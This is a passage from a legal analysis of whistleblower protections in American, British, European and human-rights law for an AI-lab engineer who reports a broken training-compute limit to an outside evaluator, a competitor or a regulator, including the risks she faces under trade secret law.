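Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann joined Boeing's audit group in January 2007. They came to believe that managers were pressing auditors to rate the company's controls as effective, and that unauthorised users could alter ratings in the software that recorded them. Both complained internally. Neumann then described the pressure to a reporter from the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* who had come to his home. After a poor performance review, Tides sent the reporter work emails and internal documents. The newspaper published its article in July 2007. Boeing had been monitoring both men's computers and email, and it fired them that autumn for giving company information to outsiders without approval.

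Judge Silverman, writing for the court, said that counting a news story because it might eventually reach a regulator would be a "boundless interpretation" of the statute. The statute protects the employee only "when the information or assistance is provided to" one of the listed recipients, or when one of them is conducting the investigation. If a possible route to a regulator were enough, almost any disclosure to anyone would qualify, and the list would be pointless. The judge added that Congress could have named the media, or protected "any disclosure" as it did for federal employees, but did neither. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in October 2011 (Arnold, *SOX Whistleblower Protections Do Not Extend to Employees Disclosing Information*).

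The ruling is bad for the engineer, but her position could differ from theirs in an important way. A newspaper has no duty to tell a regulator anything. Suppose she gives the logs to an evaluator and asks it in writing to send them to the SEC, and it does. She has then caused the information to be provided to a listed recipient. If "cause information to be provided" has any meaning of its own, it should cover this case. A legal duty on the evaluator to pass the report on, such as the 72-hour rule in Anthropic's draft bill, would strengthen the argument further if the report concerned suspected fraud.

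Timing could still defeat her claim. Under the court's test, an employee has to show that her employer knew or suspected that she had engaged in protected activity. If A fires her on Monday and the evaluator writes to the SEC on Thursday, A will say that by Monday she had only talked to an evaluator. She would answer that A knew the evaluator was going to write to the SEC.

*Tides* also left one argument undecided. The National Whistleblowers Center, an advocacy group, told the court that the next paragraph of the statute might protect disclosures to the media. That paragraph covers employees who assist in a proceeding "filed or about to be filed", and it has no list of recipients. The judge declined to consider the argument because the auditors hadn't raised it themselves. The argument could help the engineer if the evaluator's work was contributing to a case against A, but it would be hard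 to sustain if nobody had planned a case.

### Nuclear, environmental and workplace safety law

Other federal statutes have produced the opposite result on similar facts. The Labor Department, which hears retaliation complaints under federal nuclear and environmental laws, has protected employees who took their concerns to newspapers or citizen groups. In an early case, *Wedderspoon v. Milligan* (1980), it applied the federal water pollution law to protect a worker who had spoken to the press. In *Donovan v. R.D. Andersen Construction* (1982), a federal court in Kansas reached a similar result under the general workplace safety law.

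The difference is mainly in the drafting. The nuclear statute protects an employee who has "caused to be commenced" a proceeding, or who assists in "any other action to carry out the purposes" of the law. The statute lists recipients for some kinds of report, but these phrases aren't tied to that list. The Labor Department's workplace safety regulations explain that an employee can cause proceedings without starting them herself, if she "sets into motion activities of others" that result in them.

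On that approach, a report to an evaluator who then alerted the authorities would clearly be protected. But the engineer can't rely on these statutes when reporting a breach of a training limit, because they apply to radiation, pollution and hazards to workers. They are more useful as models for an AI law. Congress could protect many reports to verifiers, without mentioning verifiers, by copying the nuclear statute's wording instead of Sarbanes-Oxley's.

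### What A believes she will do next

Section 1102.5 doesn't mention causing information to be provided, but it bans punishing an employee because she "may disclose" information to a listed recipient. This shifts the focus from the evaluator to A's state of mind.

The clause fits a report to an evaluator better than one to a competitor. An engineer who tells an evaluator that A is breaking its published framework has shown that she is willing to go outside her chain of command, and A might well expect the attorney general to hear of it next. If A's managers discuss that possibility in writing before dismissing her, she could have a good case even though she told nobody on the list.

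Without such evidence, she would have to rely on inference. A could say it was unhappy about what she told the evaluator and had never thought about the attorney general. The opinion in *Kolla's* doesn't settle how much proof of an employer's belief the clause requires. Liu's broad reading of "disclosing" suggests the court wouldn't be strict about this, but the employee still has to connect the dismissal to a listed recipient.

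### Statutes that name private recipients

A statute that named the evaluator would make these arguments unnecessary. Legislatures have done this in other fields, and the closest model is in health care.

California's Health and Safety Code, section 1278.5, forbids health facilities from retaliating against a patient, employee, doctor or other health care worker for presenting a complaint or report to "an entity or agency responsible for accrediting or evaluating the facility". The Joint Commission, a private nonprofit, accredits many American hospitals, so the section protects a nurse who reports unsafe care to it or cooperates with its investigation. If the hospital knows about her complaint and punishes her within 120 days of it, the law presumes retaliation unless the hospital rebuts the presumption.

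This section solves several of the engineer's problems. It defines the evaluator by function, so it doesn't matter whether the evaluator is private, who pays it or whether the state has licensed it. It also covers concerns about the quality of care even when the nurse can't point to an illegal act. With very little new wording, an AI version could protect reports to any entity responsible for evaluating a frontier developer.

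The leading case under section 1278.5 is *Fahlen v. Sutter Central Valley Hospitals* (2014). A hospital in Modesto ended a kidney specialist's right to practise there after he complained about the nurses' care of patients. California's supreme court held that he could sue under the section without first getting a court to overturn the hospital's decision. But he had complained to the hospital itself, so the case didn't test the section's clause on accreditors.

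Congress wrote a similar protection into the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Patient safety organisations collect reports of medical errors and near misses from hospitals and look for patterns. They can be private, but the federal government keeps a list of those that meet its criteria. Under 42 U.S.C. 299b-22(e), a hospital may not punish someone for reporting in good faith, either directly to a patient safety organisation or to the hospital "with the intention of having the information reported" to one. The second protection addresses the problem in *Tides* because it covers a report intended for a patient safety organisation even if the report never reaches one. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for reinstatement and back pay.

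The same statute makes much of the information that hospitals assemble for these organisations privileged and confidential, so hospitals can report mistakes without handing evidence to people who want to sue them. A law on broken safety commitments probably should not copy this feature, because if everything A's engineers told an evaluator became confidential, B might never learn that A had exceeded the limit.

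Section 1317AAC of Australia's Corporations Act lists the people inside and around a company who can receive a protected disclosure. They include its officers and senior managers, its auditor and the members of an audit team, its actuary, and anyone the company has authorised to receive such disclosures. An auditor can receive them without the company's authorisation, but in a statute about companies, "auditor" most naturally means the firm that examines the accounts. A safety evaluator would therefore probably need the company's authorisation.

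Once a company gives that authorisation, the Act forbids retaliation against the discloser and shields her from civil and criminal liability for making the disclosure and from claims under her contract. In American terms, she gets retaliation protection and secrecy immunity from the same law. The disclosure can concern "misconduct, or an improper state of affairs", which includes conduct that endangers the public, so it doesn't always have to involve a breach of law. British law also recognises channels that an employer has authorised.

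The Australian method is weak because a company can decline to authorise anyone, or can authorise a verifier it expects to be lenient. California's accreditor clause leaves the company no such choice. An AI statute could combine the two methods by automatically protecting reports to evaluators that the law requires and letting the developer authorise voluntary ones.

### Protection for the evaluators themselves

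An embedded evaluator also needs protection if she discovers a violation herself or wants to pass the engineer's report to the attorney general. LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation providers who make reports or take part in government investigations. LawAI considers this a serious gap because AI companies often use contractors for safety testing.

The evaluator does have some protection against her own employer. Section 1102.5 would cover METR's employees in California, for instance. The section refers to "a violation of state or federal statute" and doesn't expressly require the violation to be the employer's own. If a METR researcher told the attorney general that A had broken SB 53, METR probably couldn't fire her for it.

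But A has a stronger motive than METR to punish her. A could cancel her login, ask METR to replace her, or decline to renew the arrangement, and section 1102.5 might not prevent this, because A doesn't employ her. The literal reading of "covered employee" would help her here as well, since the California Legislature barred a frontier developer from retaliating against "a covered employee", not "its" covered employees. The earlier objections to that reading still apply.

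S. 1792 would only partly improve matters. It covers independent contractors, so it would protect an expert whom A paid directly for her work. But it defines an employer as someone who compensates an individual for work. METR pays its own researchers, so A probably wouldn't be their employer under the bill. To cover them, Congress would need to bar developers from retaliating against an outside evaluator's staff.

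Sarbanes-Oxley goes further for publicly traded companies. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the two plaintiffs worked for private firms that managed the Fidelity mutual funds, which were subject to the Act but had no employees. The Supreme Court held that the Act protects employees of a public company's private contractors. It stressed that Congress was responding to the collapse of Enron, whose outside accountants and lawyers were well placed to see the fraud. The same reasoning fits an evaluator who finds that a listed AI company has lied to its shareholders about safety. The holding clearly bars her own firm from punishing her, but it doesn't follow that the developer must keep giving her access.

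AB 1405 does contain a narrow ban on retaliation. A registered auditor may not punish an employee for telling the attorney general, the Labor Commissioner or the new state register that the auditor itself is breaking the law's rules. This could cover broken commitments by developers indirectly, because the rules in CalMatters' text require an audit report to describe whether the company has followed its internal safety standards, where these are within the scope of the audit. If an auditor knew that A had exceeded its limit and left this out of the report, one of the auditor's employees could report the omission and be protected. The clause won't matter much before 2029, when registration becomes compulsory.

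An evaluator's firm has no comparable protection. None of these provisions requires A to keep working with METR after METR has reported it. An evaluator who knows that one report could end her organisation's access may hesitate to report, even if her own job is safe.

### The engineer and the embedded evaluator

Suppose A publishes its training limit in its safety framework and gives an embedded evaluator the access that METR has at Anthropic. The engineer shows the evaluator the logs of the oversized run. A dismisses her a week later, before anyone has told the authorities.

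Under California law, the engineer would first argue that the evaluator was "another covered employee". This would work only if a court read the definition literally and she was a covered employee herself. She probably isn't one if she builds training systems and has no responsibility for safety incidents. She would then have only section 1102.5, whose wording about "another employee" is even less helpful, and she would have to show that A feared a report to the government.

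The engineer might do better to claim that her dismissal violated public policy. She would have to base that policy on existing law, and SB 53 gives her some support. It requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and it forbids the developer to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with that framework. If A had assured the evaluator that every run was within the limit, she could argue that A fired her for correcting a statement that the law prohibits. This argument is more natural than any she could make after telling B, but it would be new to a court, and SB 53 doesn't expressly require employees to be frank with evaluators.

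A's permission to talk to the evaluator would remove its best excuse for dismissing her, but wouldn't give her a right to keep her job. Boeing justified its dismissals by pointing to company rules against releasing information. A couldn't easily do that if its own rules let staff share training data with the evaluator, and it would struggle to claim that she had misused a trade secret. But most American employees work at will, which means that their employer can dismiss them without giving a good reason.

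She can improve her position a great deal by also telling someone on the list, preferably before she speaks to the evaluator. Covered employees can report through the attorney general's whistleblower hotline under SB 53, and other employees can report a violation to the attorney general under section 1102.5. If A then dismissed her, she would still have to show that the official report contributed to the decision. A's defence would be weaker than if she had gone to B, since a conversation that A had allowed is a poor independent reason to fire someone.

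Even without the hotline, she would have a good argument under S. 1792 if her report met the bill's subject test. She would have to show that the evaluator was working for A and that she reasonably believed the evaluator could investigate or address the problem. A message from A inviting staff to take safety concerns to the evaluator would be strong evidence of both. If the evaluator worked on terms like Apollo's at OpenAI, an engineer who was not on the approved list would find the second point much harder to prove, because she would know that the evaluator had to involve A before discussing her concern in any depth.

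## Reports to outsiders under British and European law

In England, Wales and Scotland, Part IVA of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* can protect a report to anyone, including a newspaper or a competitor, but it generally sets more conditions the further the recipient is from the employer. The engineer needs little more than a reasonable belief to tell her manager about the oversized training run, but she has to meet several further conditions to tell B.

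Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, so these rules cover many people who might see a developer break a commitment. Suppose the engineer works in A's London office.

### What counts as wrongdoing in Britain

Under section 43B, a worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing. The engineer's report could fit two of these: a person's actual or likely failure to comply with "any legal obligation", and a danger to someone's health or safety.

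A contract can create a legal obligation for this purpose. In *Parkins v Sodexho* (2002), the Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals from Britain's employment tribunals, accepted that an employer's breach of a worker's employment contract was enough. The statutory wording isn't limited to employment contracts, so A's breach of a binding agreement with B should count too. The engineer is therefore better placed than her Californian counterpart, who has to find a violation of a statute or regulation unless SB 53's catastrophic-risk rule covers her.

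In *Eiger Securities v Korshunova* (2016), the appeal tribunal held that the worker must have a legal obligation in mind, and that it isn't enough for conduct to seem wrong or depart from guidance. The White House accord is voluntary, so it probably wouldn't count as a legal obligation. If A's training limit were only an unenforceable pledge of that kind, the engineer would have to show that she reasonably believed the run had put people in danger.

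*Parkins* let workers use the Act in disputes about their own contracts, and Parliament added the public interest requirement in 2013 to stop this. The requirement isn't very demanding. In *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* (2017), a senior manager at an estate agency complained that the company was misstating its accounts, which reduced the commission of about 100 managers, including him. The Court of Appeal upheld a finding that he reasonably believed his disclosure was in the public interest, even though his own commission was his main concern. If A and B adopted the limit to protect the public, A would have a poor argument that their agreement is a private matter between two businesses.

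### Reports that count as telling the employer

Section 43C protects a report to the employer. It also protects a report to another person if the worker reasonably believes that the failure relates "solely or mainly" to that person's conduct, or to a matter for which that person is legally responsible.

The second rule is useful inside a corporate group. If A's British subsidiary employs the engineer but its American parent carried out the run, she can tell the parent. The rule doesn't protect her if she tells the embedded evaluator, the forum or B, because none of them exceeded the limit or had legal responsibility for A's training. It would protect her if she told the evaluator only if her complaint were about the evaluator's own conduct, for instance that it had seen the logs and left them out of its report.

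Section 43C(2) is more promising. If an employer has authorised a worker to use a procedure for reporting to someone else, a report under that procedure counts as a report to the employer. Lawyers long assumed the provision was meant for whistleblowing hotlines, as Crossland Solicitors' *Whistleblowing* notes, and there was little case law on it until *Chase v Northern Housing Consortium* (2025).

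Mrs Chase was the procurement director of a publicly funded nonprofit. She raised concerns about possible fraud and thought her employer was ignoring them. The employer appointed an external auditor to review its compliance with procurement rules, and she gave the auditor further information. She resigned in 2021 and claimed that her employer had mistreated her for speaking up. The employment tribunal held that her report to the auditor didn't qualify for protection, because the auditor had no responsibility within the organisation.

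The appeal tribunal disagreed. As the law firm HSF Kramer explains, the first tribunal's requirement would exclude every third party and leave section 43C(2) with no effect. The test is whether the employer set up a procedure that workers could be expected, expressly or by implication, to use for protected disclosures. The employer doesn't have to invite new allegations expressly. Since Mrs Chase had complained that managers were playing down misconduct, she was highly likely to tell the auditor more. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, the judge was also concerned that employers could otherwise avoid the whistleblowing rules by outsourcing their investigations.

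Employment Cases Update (2025) reported that the judge found so many problems with the original decision that she sent Mrs Chase's claim to a new tribunal to consider afresh. Both firms therefore probably overstate Mrs Chase's success when they describe her disclosure as protected. The test is still the best guide to how section 43C(2) applies to a private verifier.

If A gave an evaluator the access that METR has at Anthropic, the engineer would have a good case. A would have let its staff talk to the evaluator, and an evaluator who asks how a company manages its risks is very likely to hear about failures. A could reply that it had set up a research arrangement rather than a complaints procedure. Mrs Chase's auditor was also looking into the subject of her earlier allegations, whereas an embedded evaluator has a more general task. But the appeal tribunal read the section broadly to protect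 disclosures in the public interest, which favours the engineer.

Her case would be much weaker under terms like Apollo's at OpenAI. Section 43C(2) refers to a procedure "whose use by him is authorised by his employer", so the employer must have authorised that particular worker to use it. If A authorised only certain staff to talk to the evaluator and she wasn't one of them, her report to the evaluator probably wouldn't count as a report to A.

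A's membership of an industry forum, or its agreement with B, doesn't by itself authorise staff to report to the forum or to B. But the section doesn't limit whom an employer can choose to receive reports. If A expressly authorised its staff to report breaches of the training limit to B, a report to B would count as a report to A, with no extra conditions. This is the clearest way to make a competitor an eligible recipient under any statute discussed so far, but it depends on A's consent, which developers would have to give one another in a private agreement.

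### Prescribed persons

Section 43F protects reports to people and bodies that a government minister has prescribed by order. The worker must reasonably believe that the failure falls within the recipient's remit and that her information is substantially true.

No AI body appears to be on the list. The AI Security Institute researches advanced AI and tests ways to reduce its risks, but it is part of the Cabinet Office and not a regulator. *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework*, Harris, Morris and colleagues' summary of their review for the government, reports that the technology sector has no specific prescribed person and that workers struggle to identify the right one. An order that took effect on 2 June 2026 added several recipients, including the Solicitors Regulation Authority (2026), but apparently none for AI.

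Britain may not get an obvious candidate soon. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised stronger protection against AI threats. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the announcement contained no new regulatory powers and imposed no obligations on AI developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*.

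The engineer could still report to someone with a broader remit. The government's list of prescribed persons, *Whistleblowing* (2025), includes the Health and Safety Executive for risks to public health and safety "arising out of or in connection with the activities of persons at work". Read literally, those words cover a dangerous training run. She could also tell her member of Parliament, who can receive reports on matters within the other prescribed persons' remits. Neither is likely to have the expertise to interpret her logs. If her only complaint is that A broke its contract with B, it might not fall within anyone's remit.

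Private organisations can be on the list. The National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children, a charity, is on it for child welfare. A minister could therefore prescribe a private verifier by order, without a new Act of Parliament. The order would have to define the verifier's remit, and the verifier would have to publish annual reports on the disclosures it received. An insider's report to the verifier would then qualify whether or not A had authorised it. An industry forum or B would be a strange choice, since the other prescribed bodies are mostly regulators and other public bodies.

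### Wider disclosures

Section 43G can protect a report to anyone else, but the worker has to satisfy several conditions together:

1. She reasonably believes that the information, and any allegation in it, is substantially true.
2. She isn't acting for personal gain.
3. At least one of three things is true. She has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing, or she reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she does. The third possibility is that nobody is prescribed for this kind of failure and she reasonably believes that her employer would conceal or destroy the evidence.
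4. It is reasonable for her to make the disclosure in all the circumstances.

The engineer could meet the third condition by telling her manager first. She might also be able to use the route based on concealed evidence if she complained only about a breach of contract. If she complained about a danger to the public, A could argue that she could have reported it to the Health and Safety Executive.

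The reasonableness condition would probably decide her case. A tribunal must consider who received the report, how serious the failure is, and whether it is continuing or likely to happen again. If she had reported it before, the tribunal also considers what the first recipient did about it and whether she followed any procedure that A had authorised. It must also consider whether the disclosure breaches a duty of confidentiality that A owes to someone else, so customer data in the logs would count against her. Her own duty of confidence to A isn't a listed factor, but the tribunal can consider it as part of the circumstances.

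An embedded evaluator is a good recipient under this test, even for an engineer who isn't on A's approved list. If her manager did nothing and A was planning another oversized run, a tribunal would have to weigh the evaluator's expertise and duties of confidentiality against A's rule about who could speak to the evaluator.

The forum is less suitable because A and its competitors run it. The engineer would have a stronger case if she told only the forum's own staff and they had a defined role in checking the commitment.

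B would be the hardest of the three to justify. *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre* (2004) gives her some help. Mrs Street, an administrator at an advice centre, accused its manager of fraud in a letter to the treasurer of a council that helped fund the centre. The tribunal accepted that the disclosure was reasonable, but she lost because the Act then required good faith and she had acted out of personal hostility towards the manager. Parliament removed that requirement in 2013. A worker who acts in bad faith now keeps her protection, though a tribunal can reduce her compensation by up to a quarter.

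Like the council, B has a legitimate interest in knowing whether another organisation is keeping its side of an arrangement, but B can also use confidential information about A to compete with it. The engineer's case would be strongest if she had raised the matter with A and the evaluator first, told a senior safety official at B only that A had exceeded the limit, and shared none of the logs. She would fail the second condition if she hoped for a job or payment from B in return.

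Section 43H removes the need to report internally first if the failure is "exceptionally serious". The conditions on truth, personal gain and reasonableness still apply, and the tribunal must pay particular attention to who received the report. According to the government's guidance, *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*, the legislation doesn't define "exceptionally serious" and leaves tribunals to decide case by case. Slightly exceeding the limit probably wouldn't qualify. The engineer would have a better argument if the run had produced a model that A couldn't reliably control. Even then, she would need to explain why she told a competitor rather than an official or the evaluator.

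Such a flexible test makes it hard for workers to know in advance whether the law will protect them. Harris and colleagues note that workers can seek redress under the Act only through employment tribunals, where cases can be long and costly. Mrs Chase left her job in 2021 and was still waiting for a reliable decision in July 2025.

### The European Union's three kinds of report

The EU's whistleblower law, Directive 2019/1937, sets minimum standards for the 27 member states. It covers breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety, data protection and financial services, so A's breach of a contract with B wouldn't qualify by itself. The reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and falls within the directive's scope, but her motive is irrelevant.

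The directive protects three kinds of report:

- An internal report goes through a channel within the company. Companies with at least 50 workers generally have to provide one.
- An external report goes to a competent authority, which a member state has designated, or to a relevant EU body. The worker doesn't have to report internally first.
- A public disclosure puts the information in the public domain. Article 15 protects it if an authority has already received a report and failed to take appropriate action in time. It also protects a worker who goes straight to the public because she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an external report would lead to retaliation or have little prospect of success.

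Suppose the engineer now works in A's Dublin office and sends B a confidential message. She hasn't used A's internal channel, told an authority or made the information public. The same is true if she writes to the forum or to an evaluator with no role in A's reporting system. The directive could therefore protect her if she published the evidence on a website but not if she showed it privately to one expert.

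Article 8(5) provides a partial way around this by letting a company appoint a third party to operate its internal channel. The directive's preamble mentions auditors and outside lawyers as possible operators, provided they guarantee independence and confidentiality. If A appointed METR, a report to METR through the channel would count as internal. METR or A would have to acknowledge it within seven days and give the engineer feedback within three months of that acknowledgement.

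Article 8(5) is narrower than the British rule in *Chase* because it requires the third party to be operating a reporting channel, whereas a British worker can argue that her employer implicitly authorised the evaluator. A forum run by A's competitors would struggle to show that it was independent, and B would struggle even more.

The directive also restricts what the operator can pass on. Article 16 protects the reporter's identity and any information from which someone could work it out, unless she gives explicit consent or the law requires disclosure in an investigation. If only three people had access to the logs, METR might need the engineer's consent before describing the logs to B.

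The directive protects embedded evaluators more broadly than the American laws do. Article 4 covers people who work under the supervision of a company's contractors, which should include a METR researcher at A if METR is A's contractor. It also extends protection, where relevant, to legal entities that the reporter works for. The directive's examples of retaliation include cancelling a contract for goods or services early. If a METR researcher reported A to an authority and A ended METR's contract in response, METR itself might have a claim, which addresses a problem the US statutes left unsolved. A decision not to renew the contract would be harder to challenge.

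The engineer might also argue that the evaluator is a "facilitator", which the directive defines as a person who confidentially helps a reporter in a work-related context. That status would protect an evaluator who helped her prepare a report to an authority, but it wouldn't make their conversation a protected report if she never made one.

### Breaches of the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied the directive to infringements of the Act. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened an online tool for whistleblowers in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and in any official EU language. The AI Office is the European recipient most likely to have both the authority and the expertise to deal with the engineer's report.

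The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so employees can't report breaches of those duties until then. The delay doesn't affect the separate duties of companies that develop general-purpose models, and those duties matter more for commitments between frontier developers.

These duties still don't include a limit on training. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The engineer would therefore need to connect the oversized run to one of these duties. She might show that A failed to notify the Commission, gave it false figures, or abandoned a limit that was an essential part of how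 A controlled the model's risks.

### National laws that go further

Member states can give whistleblowers more protection than the directive requires. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014 is especially relevant because many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin. Like British law, it covers breaches of legal obligations in general, except those under the worker's own employment contract. It therefore probably covers a breach of A's agreement with B.

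Section 10 of the Irish Act covers disclosures to recipients outside the usual channels. Its conditions resemble the directive's conditions for public disclosure, including earlier reports that brought no appropriate action and an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. But the worker doesn't have to make the information public, so the section fills the directive's gap for confidential reports. An evaluator with no formal role in A's reporting system could be an eligible recipient. B might be too, although an Irish court could be reluctant to extend the section to a competitor.

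Ireland also has prescribed persons, and none of the most recent additions deals with AI. A June 2026 order, the *Protected Disclosures Act 2014 (Disclosure to Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026*, added bodies responsible for retirement savings, gambling and the maritime area.

A 2022 reform in France expanded the directive's definition of a facilitator to include nonprofit organisations as well as individuals. An organisation like METR could therefore be protected itself when it helped a French employee make a report. As under the directive, this protection depends on the employee going on to use a recognised route.

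### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Convention on Human Rights also offers protection in the 46 states it binds, including the United Kingdom and every EU member. Article 10 protects freedom of expression, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has applied it to whistleblowers in public and private jobs. A worker can't sue her employer there, but if she loses her case in the national courts, she can complain that the state failed to protect her rights.

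*Guja v. Moldova* (2008) established the test. Iacob Guja, the head of the press office at Moldova's public prosecution service, gave a newspaper two letters that suggested politicians were interfering in criminal cases. The service dismissed him. In ruling for him, the court considered six questions:

1. Did he have another effective way to report the problem?
2. How much public interest was there in the information?
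3. Was it authentic?
4. How much damage did the disclosure do to the employer?
5. What was his motive?
6. How severe was the punishment?

In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), the court applied these criteria to the dismissal of a nurse, Brigitte Heinisch. She had repeatedly warned her managers that a Berlin nursing home was dangerously short of staff. She then filed a criminal complaint against her employer and was dismissed. The court found that the German courts had failed to strike a fair balance between her rights and her employer's reputation, and noted that her internal warnings had achieved nothing.

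*Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) is the most useful case for the engineer, since it involved a private employer's confidential documents and no clear breach of law. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC and gave a journalist 16 documents about the tax affairs of multinational companies. Luxembourg's courts fined him €1,000. The Strasbourg court ruled for him by 12 votes to 5. It held that the public interest can extend beyond illegal acts to lawful but reprehensible conduct and to matters that cause serious public debate. A broken voluntary commitment on AI safety could easily fall into one of these categories, so the subject test would be less of an obstacle in Strasbourg than under most of the statutes.

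The choice of channel would be a much bigger obstacle to a report to B. The court normally expects a worker to try a superior or a competent authority first and to go public only as a last resort. It accepts exceptions when internal channels are unreliable, or when the problem is part of the employer's normal business, as it was for Halet. The engineer could argue that a private message to B harmed A less than a newspaper article would have. But the court gives weight to disclosures largely because they inform the public, and a message to B alone doesn't. She would also have to explain why she didn't use the AI Office's tool or speak to the evaluator.

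Her motive could also be challenged. In *Guja*, the court said that a disclosure motivated by personal grievance or the expectation of personal advantage wouldn't justify a particularly strong level of protection. An engineer who was interviewing for a job at B or owned shares in it would find it very hard to show that she was acting in the public interest. Without such ties, she could say that she wanted both companies to keep to a limit that protected the public, but her actions would have to fit that explanation. Sending B the training logs would weaken that explanation, because it would give B commercially valuable details that it didn't need in order to learn of the breach.

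She would also have to check her facts carefully. In *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), a doctor told prosecutors that a colleague might be killing patients. He had relied on incomplete electronic records, and the paper files would have shown his suspicion to be unfounded. The court upheld his dismissal even though it accepted that he hadn't acted from improper motives. An engineer who accused A on the basis of one ambiguous log could lose for the same reason.

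The court hasn't excluded competitors as recipients, and it decides each case on its circumstances. The engineer might therefore have an arguable claim if A and the authorities had ignored her, the danger was serious, and she told B only what it needed to know. British courts could consider that argument even without a ruling from Strasbourg, because the Human Rights Act 1998 requires them to interpret legislation compatibly with the Convention as far as possible. In *Gilham v Ministry of Justice* (2019), the UK Supreme Court used this rule to extend whistleblower protection to a judge whom the Employment Rights Act didn't otherwise cover. The engineer could ask a tribunal to apply the same rule in deciding whether telling B was reasonable under section 43G.

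## Trade secrets and confidentiality agreements

Retaliation protection doesn't stop A from suing the engineer under contract and trade secret law over A's training logs. The laws that protect her from these lawsuits have their own rules about who can receive a disclosure, and those rules don't match the lists of recipients in the retaliation statutes.

### What she risks without immunity

Suppose the engineer is back in California and emails the logs of the oversized run to B.

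A's simplest claim would be for breach of contract. Technology companies generally require staff to sign confidentiality agreements, which tend to cover any non-public business information, whether or not it is valuable enough to be a trade secret. A would need to show that she broke the agreement and prove a loss to recover much money.

A could also sue her for misappropriation. Under the U.S. *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016*, this includes disclosing a trade secret without the owner's consent when you know you have a duty to keep it secret. The definition has no exception for good motives. A could ask for an injunction and compensation, plus up to twice that amount in additional damages if she acted wilfully and maliciously. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order officers to seize her laptop before she can respond.

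An embedded evaluator is a much safer recipient than B because disclosing a trade secret is misappropriation only if the owner hasn't consented. If A lets its staff share training data with METR, as Anthropic does, the engineer can show a METR researcher the logs without misappropriating anything, so she needs no immunity for doing so.

Theft of trade secrets is also a federal crime. The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets a maximum of ten years in prison under section 1832, but a prosecutor has to prove more than A would in a civil case. The engineer must have intended to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than A, and she must have intended or known that this would injure A. A prosecutor would struggle to show that she meant to enrich B if she sent only a one-line warning, but a jury might infer it if she attached logs that could help B train its models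 more efficiently.

Section 1831 covers economic espionage and raises the maximum penalty to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine. It applies if she intends or knows that the offence will benefit a foreign government or a body such a government controls. Sending the logs to a state-controlled developer abroad would therefore be much more dangerous than sending them to a private American one. The benefit doesn't have to be economic, so the section could conceivably cover a report to a foreign regulator, such as the EU's AI Office. Prosecution for an honest report of that kind seems very unlikely, but federal whistleblower immunity wouldn't rule it out, because that immunity doesn't cover reports to foreign officials.

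### The federal immunity

Congress added this immunity in 2016, as 18 U.S.C. 1833(b). CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017) explains that Congress was worried about companies using confidentiality agreements to discourage reports of illegal activity. An individual can't be liable under any federal or state trade secret law for a disclosure that meets three conditions:

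1. She makes it in confidence.
2. She makes it to an attorney, or to an official at any level of American government. It can reach the official "directly or indirectly".
3. She makes it solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The immunity also covers documents that someone files under seal in a lawsuit, which means that the public can't read them.

The second condition allows reports to any government official, whereas an earlier version of section 1833 covered only reports to government bodies with lawful authority over the violation. The engineer could therefore send the logs to California's Office of Emergency Services without losing her immunity, even though the office isn't on SB 53's list of recipients.

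The term "an attorney" is also broad, because it isn't limited to the reporter's own lawyer. If the engineer gave the logs in confidence to METR's lawyer, solely so that METR could report a violation of SB 53, the wording would seem to cover her. She could argue the same about B's lawyer, but a court would probably be sceptical. B's lawyer works in B's interests and would normally have to tell B anything important, so the engineer would struggle to show that she sent the logs solely to report or investigate a violation.

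The third condition is the hardest to meet. It excludes broken promises and dangers that violate no law, even though SB 53 and New York's section 740 can both protect an employee's job when she reports such a danger. She could therefore warn California's attorney general about a catastrophic risk, keep her job and still face a trade secret claim. The word "solely" also creates a problem if she has mixed motives. If she sends the logs to an official partly in the hope that B will find out, A could argue that she had a second purpose.

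There are other gaps:

- The immunity applies to trade secret law, and a claim for breach of a confidentiality agreement is ordinarily a contract claim.
- It protects "an individual". A METR researcher who sent the logs to an official would qualify, but METR as an organisation might not.
- It covers disclosing a secret, and doesn't expressly cover copying one beforehand. The engineer could reply that she has to copy the logs in order to hand them over. The amendment that Leahy and Grassley (2016) proposed in the Senate, which became the immunity, states that it does not excuse unlawful access to material. She would be in trouble if she had broken into a system she wasn't allowed to use.

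The same amendment requires employers to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer can't recover the extra damages or its legal fees from anyone it didn't notify.

### Reports that reach the government through a verifier

The words "directly or indirectly" could help the engineer if she gives the logs to an evaluator and asks it to pass them to the attorney general. The auditors in *Tides v. Boeing* lost because a newspaper article might never have led to a report to the authorities, but Congress expressly allowed for an intermediary in this immunity. The immunity must also cover her disclosure to the intermediary, because otherwise "indirectly" would have very little effect.

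She would still have to meet the other conditions. An evaluator with a duty of confidentiality is a good intermediary, unlike a journalist. She should ask the evaluator in writing to send the logs to a named official, because the request would be evidence of her purpose. If she instead asked the evaluator to decide what to do, A could say that she was seeking advice or publicity.

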